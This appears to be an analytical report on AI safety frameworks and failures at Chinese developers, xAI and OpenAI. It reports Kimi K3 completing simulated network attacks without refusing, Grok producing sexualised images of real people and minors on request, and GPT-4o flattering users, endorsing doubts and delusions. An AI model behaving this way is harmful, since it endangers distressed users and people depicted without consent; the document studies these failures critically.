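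One clause of the Chinese commitments requires "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", without specifying any. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the Seoul commitments have no such clause. But the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches one, which the Chinese text largely lacks. The Chinese text also sets no deadline for publishing a framework and doesn't require companies to publish test results for each model, so outsiders could not have told from the commitments whether DeepSeek had red-teamed R1 thoroughly or barely at all.

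The commitments may matter more than their wording suggests. Singer points out that a ministry guides the alliance behind them, and that its earlier recommendations formed the basis of Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, issued an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds promises to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings and to cooperate internationally, but it still sets no threshold at which a company must withhold a model.

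### The record to late 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and that only nine of the models had results by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

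The count measures disclosure, so a company may have tested a model without reporting it. It includes closed models as well as open ones. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not credit a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. This lowers the percentage for companies that release many variants. No matching figure exists for American developers. Still, nine results in time out of 857 is too few for the counting method alone to explain.

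Western developers of open models have a mixed record too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did substantive testing for large-scale dangers. Meta was not among the three, although its framework was by then five months old. The institute's December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) still found major gaps in risk disclosure and framework completeness at Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral still had no published framework, so outsiders had no stated limit against which to judge its open-weight releases.

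Chinese developers became more cautious about hacking during 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that was not among the first signatories of the 2024 commitments, opened its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers assessed the model in the interval. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

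That order was sensible because outsiders could test K3 while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. Moonshot then published the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Moonshot removed data about hacking before training its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, by Moonshot's own unverified figures, the model scored 81.0% on a hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement. That proposal probably didn't prompt the filtering, which had to happen before training, but earlier signals from the government may have.

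The filtering had limited success. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3.1's predecessor had scored 33 on the same test, and concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general programming skill keeps improving. OpenAI had a similar result with biology. It roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable one trained without that reduction.

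Other companies took different precautions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and that Tencent reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before its November release. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private, but safety is probably not the only reason, since it had also kept its largest model closed in 2025.

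DeepSeek seems to have acted later. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. At a conference in early November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was exploring limits on some of its models' abilities. Such limits would not affect the model the hackers already had.

### Measuring the added risk before release

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. The researchers who criticised R1, for example, could keep a copy even if DeepSeek disliked their findings. Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, because more organisations can use them to check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. It wants those defences to be widely available rather than concentrated in a few companies' products.

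Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights openly. A company short of advanced chips can't serve every customer itself, which makes open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories, according to an analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. These commercial motives don't reduce the public benefits, but they are a reason not to let the company alone weigh those benefits against the danger.

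The most important argument is that releasing one more model adds little risk if attackers can already download one that is nearly as good. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, after measuring the difference. A company that releases a model before measuring can only assume that the difference is small.

How much risk a release adds also depends on which models it is compared with. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and K3.1 was 3 points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, so by that standard it added no risk. But Anthropic controls access to Mythos 5, whereas anyone can download K3.1. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 the highest hacking score of any open-weight model, and Colville notes that the model refused none of the company's questions on safety grounds. The added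 risk looks much larger when K3.1 is compared with what attackers could already download, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in biology, but Moonshot still released the weights on 5 November.

Even a careful comparison with other open models can mislead if every developer makes it in turn. Suppose each new model scores 4 points above the last, about the margin between the modified gpt-oss and R1. After five releases, the best open model is 20 points better, though each developer could truthfully say it had added little. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute level of danger too.

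Open models are also catching up with closed ones. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Developers of open models can thus learn about many dangers from closed models that already pose them, and have some months to decide which abilities not to release.

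## Grok and the rules xAI wrote after public failures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had months of warning about one danger, and the warning came from its own product. In May 2025 Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, mentioned a recent finding that the company's chatbot, Grok, would undress photos of women on request. About seven months later, users of Musk's social network X, where Grok answers posts, had it make sexualised images of real people, by outside estimates in the millions. xAI had a safety framework in force by then, but had written it for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

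### The framework and the failures of 2025

| Date | Rule or document | Release or failure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Draft framework | |
| May 2025 | Final framework falls due but does not appear; xAI publishes Grok's system prompts | Unrequested political replies |
| July 2025 | | Antisemitic posts; launch of Grok 4 without a system card |
| August 2025 | Final framework and first model card | |
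| December 2025 | Revised framework (30 December) | Image-editing feature; flood of sexualised images begins (31 December) |
| January 2026 | Restrictions on images of real people | |
| June 2026 | Second revision of the framework | |

The draft, which met the Seoul deadline only loosely, left out the models xAI was about to sell. xAI (2025) expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development". Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, according to a disclosure xAI attached to a later version, so the draft would not have covered Grok 4's launch in July 2025.

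The draft (xAI, 2025) also printed "X%" in place of thresholds, as OpenAI's first framework had. It gave 15% as an example threshold for a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI models had already scored 35.4%.

xAI promised an updated version within three months. The first copy of the draft bears the date 10 February, which made the update due around 10 May. Wiggers reported that xAI had missed the date, as the watchdog group The Midas Project had noticed. The final text came more than three months late.

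In the meantime Grok failed twice in public. In mid-May it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and then published Grok's system prompts. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI again blamed faulty instructions, and launched Grok 4 within days.

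xAI's explanation is plausible, because a few lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers to every user at once. But xAI controls those lines, so the explanation places the fault in the company's checks on its own changes rather than in the model. xAI published the prompts in direct response to the May failure, which let outsiders see Grok's instructions. Publication could not stop the company from putting a bad instruction into use, which xAI said happened again two months later.

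### What the final framework covered

In its final framework, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) dropped the exemption for existing models and set two actual limits. It would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half of cases on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

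*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control it is supposed to guard against. It also describes the model card released with the framework as xAI's first, so Grok 4 had been on sale for about six weeks before xAI published one.

xAI weakened some commitments between the draft and the final text. It removed a sentence that counted safeguards as adequate only if the model's scores were within the stated thresholds. The draft committed xAI to "immediately notify" the police or other agencies of an imminent threat of serious harm, but under the final version it "may" notify them if it decides this is warranted. xAI also dropped proposed limits on a model's tendency to seek power or resist correction.

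The framework did not address either of the year's failures. xAI planned to test for deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery of the user), but not for hateful posts or unprompted political claims. It used system prompts as a safeguard but did not require changes to them to be tested. Six weeks after the antisemitic posts, xAI reported that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world use. It could report this because its examples of such propensities were deception and sycophancy.

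There is also little reason to think the failures produced the framework. xAI had promised it in February, before either failure, and it covers the same subjects as the draft. Embarrassment in July may have led xAI to finish it sooner.

xAI counted Grok's public presence on X as a risk control because staff could watch people use it and respond quickly to problems. This resembles OpenAI's iterative deployment and is just as unsuited to harms that a company cannot reverse. For example, a quick correction does little for a woman whose undressed likeness has already circulated among strangers.

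### The image-editing feature

xAI released an "edit image" feature for Grok in the second half of December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*. A user could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for a sexualised version. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of requests to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account published the results on X, often where the person in the photo could see them.

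The safeguards at launch were limited. xAI had a general policy that its models should refuse clearly criminal requests that risked severe harm, and X removed illegal posts and suspended accounts. But the input and output filters described in the framework were for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by *The Washington Post* and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). People suing xAI also allege that it lacked guardrails that were standard in the industry. The number of images makes it plausible that whatever guardrails existed did not work.

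xAI offered what a European Commission spokesman called a "spicy mode" without a reliable way to filter out harmful sexual content. When OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-3, it banned all adult material.

### Counting the images

The best-known figures come from *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to The Decoder, they counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Eunews (2026) reports the Center's broader figure of 3 million sexualised images, about 20,000 of them showing children. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) puts the number showing minors at 23,000.

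These figures are best read as estimates. The Center classed about 65% of Grok's images as sexualised, and if 3 million is 65% of the total, Grok made roughly 4.6 million images in the period. That is too many to inspect by eye in a few weeks, so the totals must depend on a sample, automated sorting or both. The figure for children is less reliable because it is under 1% of the sexualised images, so a small error in judging age would change it a lot.

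A sexualised image is not necessarily illegal. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 pictures of minors as child sexual abuse material, while the British regulator Ofcom says only that Grok's images "may amount to" it. Even if the true number were a tenth as high, that would be far too many for a company to call an occasional lapse.

### What xAI restricted, and when

X first restricted the feature on 8 January 2026, eight days after the flood of images began. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). That month, xAI also blocked users of the separate Grok app and website from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis.

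Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when prompted despite the blocks, even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a *Wired* investigation had found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

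### Misuse by users and the case for fewer limits

In its defence, X said that it removes illegal content and that anyone who uses Grok to make it will face consequences, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. xAI acted on this in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first lawsuit of this kind against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time facing suits that put the responsibility on the company.

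Musk argued for fewer restrictions on grounds of free speech. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reports that he accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Sarah Rogers, an official at the US State Department, likewise compared a possible British ban on X to Russian practice and called the images "bikini images".

Both arguments have some merit, but neither justifies letting a tool undress a real person in an image without their consent. Each image began with a user's request, and a person who makes abuse material is responsible for it. Blocking a whole social network would also silence a lot of lawful speech, and a sexual picture of an invented adult harms nobody identifiable. But punishing users is slow and happens after the harm, whereas xAI could block a category of request for everyone. It did so within about two weeks, without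 withdrawing Grok, so it could have tried the same block before launch.

### Whether the framework applied to these images

xAI's framework was in force throughout. xAI (2025) had even revised it on 30 December, the day before the flood began, to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. The revision kept the two categories of malicious use and loss of control and added the law's definition of catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a weapon of mass destruction. Sexual images appear nowhere in it.

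Only the policy on criminal requests plausibly applied. A request to undress a child shows criminal intent and risks severe harm, so on a fair reading xAI had written that its models should decline it. But no test measured whether they did, and xAI could have met both of its numerical limits while Grok was producing sexualised images in large numbers.

A safety framework that covers only catastrophic risks is defensible. Most developers write their frameworks this way and handle sexual content through usage rules, filters and pre-release tests. At xAI, those other safeguards were too weak, so anyone who judged Grok's safety by its framework would have been badly misled.

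xAI (2026) rewrote the framework again with effect from 30 June. It now names four dangers, taken from the EU's code of practice, and makes evaluation a precondition for public release. A serious incident can trigger a new assessment, as can connecting a model to xAI's other systems in a way that raises the risk. That last provision fits the editing feature on X rather well. Yet the text still does not mention sexual images. xAI leaves itself room to assess other risks, but the content of this revision follows European guidance much more closely than it follows what went wrong in January.

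### The regulators' cases

Governments responded within days. 444's *Az Európai Bizottság is kiakadt Elon Musk Grokján* (2026) reported that Malaysia and Indonesia had banned the tool and that the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year. Prosecutors in Paris widened an existing inquiry into X. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Commission opened its own on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did the same on 3 February.

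The British and European cases both concern duties that existed before the feature did. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a new function before deploying it if the function would have a critical effect on the platform's risk profile, according to the announcement quoted in Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a new assessment before any significant change to a service, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026).

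Whether X complied is still undecided, but Vergnolle gives reasons to doubt it. None of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the European law mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. A duty to assess risks in advance achieves little if platforms can leave an AI feature out of the assessment.

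British law also had a gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, because the Act does not generally cover content a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web or sharing the result. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already unlawful in Britain, but creating one became unlawful only on 6 February.

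By late 2026 neither Ofcom nor the Commission had penalised X over the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that the case was narrowed to illegal content. Ofcom dropped the questions about protecting children from pornography, without making findings, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Commission, which can fine up to 6% of turnover, was still investigating in December. Its €120 million fine against X predates the images and was for other breaches.

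The investigations changed the product. According to Ofcom, the January restrictions on standalone Grok followed its contacts with the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, even though it lacked the power to investigate that service over the images. Later talks led the company to block pornographic image generation for people in Britain and to stop its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its share sale, according to Clubic.

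### How far Grok prompted the European ban

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The law that added the ban was originally a package to simplify AI rules for business, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the flood of Grok images.

Eunews reports that the European Parliament announced in mid-January, at the height of the Grok affair, that it would push for a ban. Its committees backed the amended package on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. The Commission was not convinced at first. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen considered existing law sufficient. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the package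 offered a chance to fill a perceived "lacuna". Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and it entered into force on 27 July.

The ban's wording, like its timing, fits the incident. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold to make such images and systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. A ban on purpose-built "nudifier" apps alone would not have covered Grok, which has many other uses.

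The Grok incident was probably the decisive reason the ban entered this law in 2026, but it was not the only reason for a ban. Nudifier apps were already a problem, and the simplification package happened to be open for amendment. Without the incident, Parliament might well have legislated later or more narrowly.

The ban took effect eleven months after the flood began. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced those it had. The ban adds to the existing rules by covering anyone who puts an AI system on the market, whether or not the system is part of a large social network, and by requiring safeguards before the product goes on sale. But X already had a duty to assess the risk in advance, and the day after the ban began to apply, the Commission had still not decided whether X had breached that duty.

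## ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI's safety framework, like xAI's, leaves out most of the harms that ChatGPT users and their families have sued over. People confide in the chatbot during mental health crises, and some families say it encouraged a relative's suicide. OpenAI dealt with this danger through filters, referrals to crisis lines and, since early 2023, training its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions. But it introduced its main protections for teenagers only after a lawsuit in August 2025.

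### What the 2025 framework left out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised on 15 April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and tests must be able to measure the capability. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself on this basis.

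OpenAI now removed persuasion, which had been one of the four dangers in the first framework. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely on usage rules, such as its ban on political campaigning, and on investigating misuse. It also promised that, outside the framework, it would keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

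Critics thought OpenAI would soon need to measure persuasion, a danger it was dropping from its safety framework. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that persuasion might be especially dangerous to children and to people who know little about AI. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi recalled the old "critical" level, at which a model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He argued that OpenAI seemed to regard harm from persuasion as reversible, but that people under the influence of such a model might be persuaded not to reverse it.

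A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the change, saying that persuasion was hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a weapon or a cyberattack. That is a fair reason not to set a threshold yet, but the new framework also leaves persuasion out of its "research categories", which cover dangers that OpenAI cannot yet measure well.

The definition excludes even harms as serious as suicide. Each death is irreversible, but the framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths and focuses on outcomes that were impossible without advanced AI. OpenAI, like most developers, leaves harms below this threshold to its other safeguards.

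### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after revising the framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

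The fault came from the stage of training in which OpenAI rewards good answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so the ratings probably favoured agreement and weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had tested this and several other changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement, but it now thinks the combination caused the problem.

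The company did test the finished update before release:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and also checked answers about suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length.
- A small number of ordinary users tried it, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those to the existing version.

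None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process. Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody had asked them to look for.

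Testers were uneasy about the update, but its other results were good. OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The trial users' approval was poor evidence because a preference for agreeable answers had probably helped cause the fault.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

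On 2 May OpenAI changed its launch rules. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if user trials went well. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates, having released this one without much notice. Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin, but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

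Removing persuasion from the framework probably made no difference here, because that category concerned a model's power to change people's minds, and the updated GPT-4o was too quick to agree with them. OpenAI had a written standard before the release but added a test to enforce it only after the failure.

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment holds up fairly well in this case, since the fault was visible and the company reversed it within days. But flattery is much harder to notice when a chatbot slowly encourages a lonely person's delusion than when it praises a silly idea, and restoring the older GPT-4o did not solve that problem. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) acknowledged rare cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

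### The Raine lawsuit and what OpenAI had already planned

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Other families have since brought similar cases. OpenAI disputes the families' allegations that ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged harm, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

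OpenAI described its existing safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). Since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with sympathy. ChatGPT also directed people to crisis lines, and automatic filters blocked answers that broke the rules.

The company admitted that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. Some filters also rated messages as less serious than they were. Safeguards that weaken this way are least reliable for people who spend hours confiding in a chatbot, some of whom are likely to be in the greatest distress.

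OpenAI had planned to publish this account after its next major update but released it early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". That explains the timing of the announcement, but tracing the origin of each measure requires separate evidence. The most useful evidence is the company's post of 4 August, because it was published three weeks before the reports of the lawsuit.

| Measure | Earliest dated evidence of a plan | In use |
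|---|---|---|
| Refusal of self-harm instructions | Before the lawsuit | Early 2023 |
| Reminders to take a break | 4 August 2025 | 4 August 2025 |
| Better detection of distress | 4 August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Parental controls | 26 August 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
| A trusted contact for adults | 26 August 2025 | From May 2026 |
| Age prediction | After the lawsuit | By July 2026 |

Before the Raines sued, OpenAI was already working on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. By 4 August it had consulted more than 90 physicians and was setting up an advisory group that would include experts on young people. But its post of that date included no plan for parental controls.

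OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) said the company had begun building ways for families to use ChatGPT together "earlier this year". It promised controls within a month that would let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off features and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. The claim of an earlier start is plausible, since building all this from nothing in a few weeks would have been fast. But it is weaker evidence than the August post because OpenAI made it after the lawsuit.

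Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, took his own life in July 2025. He was an adult, so parental controls could not have helped him. His parents are also suing. According to The Decoder, they allege that ChatGPT responded approvingly to his suicidal thoughts for hours, and it reportedly offered a crisis line only once. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and had updated its model in October to recognise a crisis and calm the conversation. For adults, repairing the safeguards in long conversations mattered more than any of OpenAI's measures for teenagers.

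### Counting users in crisis

In October OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users showed signs of crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three figures for a typical week:

- 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

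In April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. With that many users, the first figure would mean 350,000 people and each of the others 750,000. The groups overlap, so adding the three totals would count some people more than once.

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed definitions of each kind of crisis, having outside experts review them, and searching real conversations for matches. Such conversations are so rare that small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. OpenAI reported 7 users in every 10,000 as possibly psychotic or manic, so if its detector wrongly flagged only 3 in every 10,000, almost half of those reported would be mistakes. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and it warns that the estimates may change substantially. The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people in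 crisis would use a popular product anyway.

The company also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three categories. The share of answers that met its standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% for other mental health problems. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another about the quality of an answer 71% to 77% of the time.

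The earlier GPT-5 had been ChatGPT's default model since August. It did best on suicide, the only one of the three subjects that OpenAI had long included in its standard safety tests. The comparison is loose because the sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Still, it fits the experience with sycophancy, that a company is more likely to release a model with a fault if none of its tests measures that fault. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models.

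OpenAI defined and measured all these improvements itself. It deliberately chose hard conversations, so a 9% failure rate on suicide does not mean that ChatGPT fails in 9% of ordinary conversations on the subject. The results still show that the company could improve the model's behaviour a lot within about two months once it measured the problem.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to be slow to address emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI says it does not measure success by the time people spend with the product.

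### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. OpenAI therefore also tried to estimate users' ages. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI announced this system after the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI was still building it in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). By July 2026, ChatGPT was using age prediction and gave people the teenage version when their age was uncertain, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*.

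OpenAI combined its measures in ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, almost a year after the lawsuit. OpenAI automatically places people in this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and families can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

OpenAI could have excluded minors altogether. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares this to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. The argument has some force for access to a study tool, but less for access to a companion for long, private conversations. OpenAI has also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but an average reveals little about the few who spend hours.

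In the first large outside test, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tried more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to teenagers. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" on 7 October. Newly created accounts linked to parents produced no alerts in its test conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and said that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the test is weaker evidence of how the alerts work in normal use. It would also mean that parents who had just linked an account had a period without protection, perhaps without knowing it.

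Other chatbot companies changed their rules for young people too. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, put limits on minors, while Meta revised its guidelines for what its chatbots may say. OpenAI uses both approaches, so its safeguards can fail if it mistakes a minor for an adult or if the model doesn't follow its guidelines. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, demanding stronger safeguards and more testing. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that the letter referred to at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part.

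### Tumbler Ridge and the rules on alerting police

In August 2025, before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on users who seemed to be planning to harm others. A small team reviewed these users' conversations and could ban their accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might inform the police. It did not report people who were a danger only to themselves, to respect their privacy.

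Sam Altman later apologised publicly for not alerting police to alarming conversations connected with the shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. OpenAI's rules allowed it to call the police, so the failure was in the threshold for doing so or in how staff applied it. People harmed or bereaved by the shooting have filed more than 30 lawsuits, Reuters reported in November. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

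On 28 April OpenAI described a broader test for calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an imminent and credible risk to others, but says the criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The August account did not include this flexibility. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the post's "reassuring tone".

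OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it was researching how to recognise danger that becomes clear only over several conversations. It now uses short safety summaries to carry relevant context into later conversations. OpenAI reports that in its own tests the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an inaccurate summary could make an innocent user look dangerous.

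A looser rule for referring users to law enforcement will catch more real threats, but it will also lead to more referrals of people who are writing fiction or venting anger. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Without one, outsiders cannot judge how many referrals concerned real threats or how many threats reviewers missed.

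### The eight states and the October protections

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. No court has found these claims to be true.

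The allegation about agreeableness recalls the GPT-4o update of April 2025 but goes further. OpenAI described that update's flattery as an accident of training that it corrected within days. According to a statement by Arizona's attorney general quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), the company had embedded "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelmed its safeguards. A court would need evidence of what OpenAI knew about the model's behaviour before and after the update to decide between these accounts.

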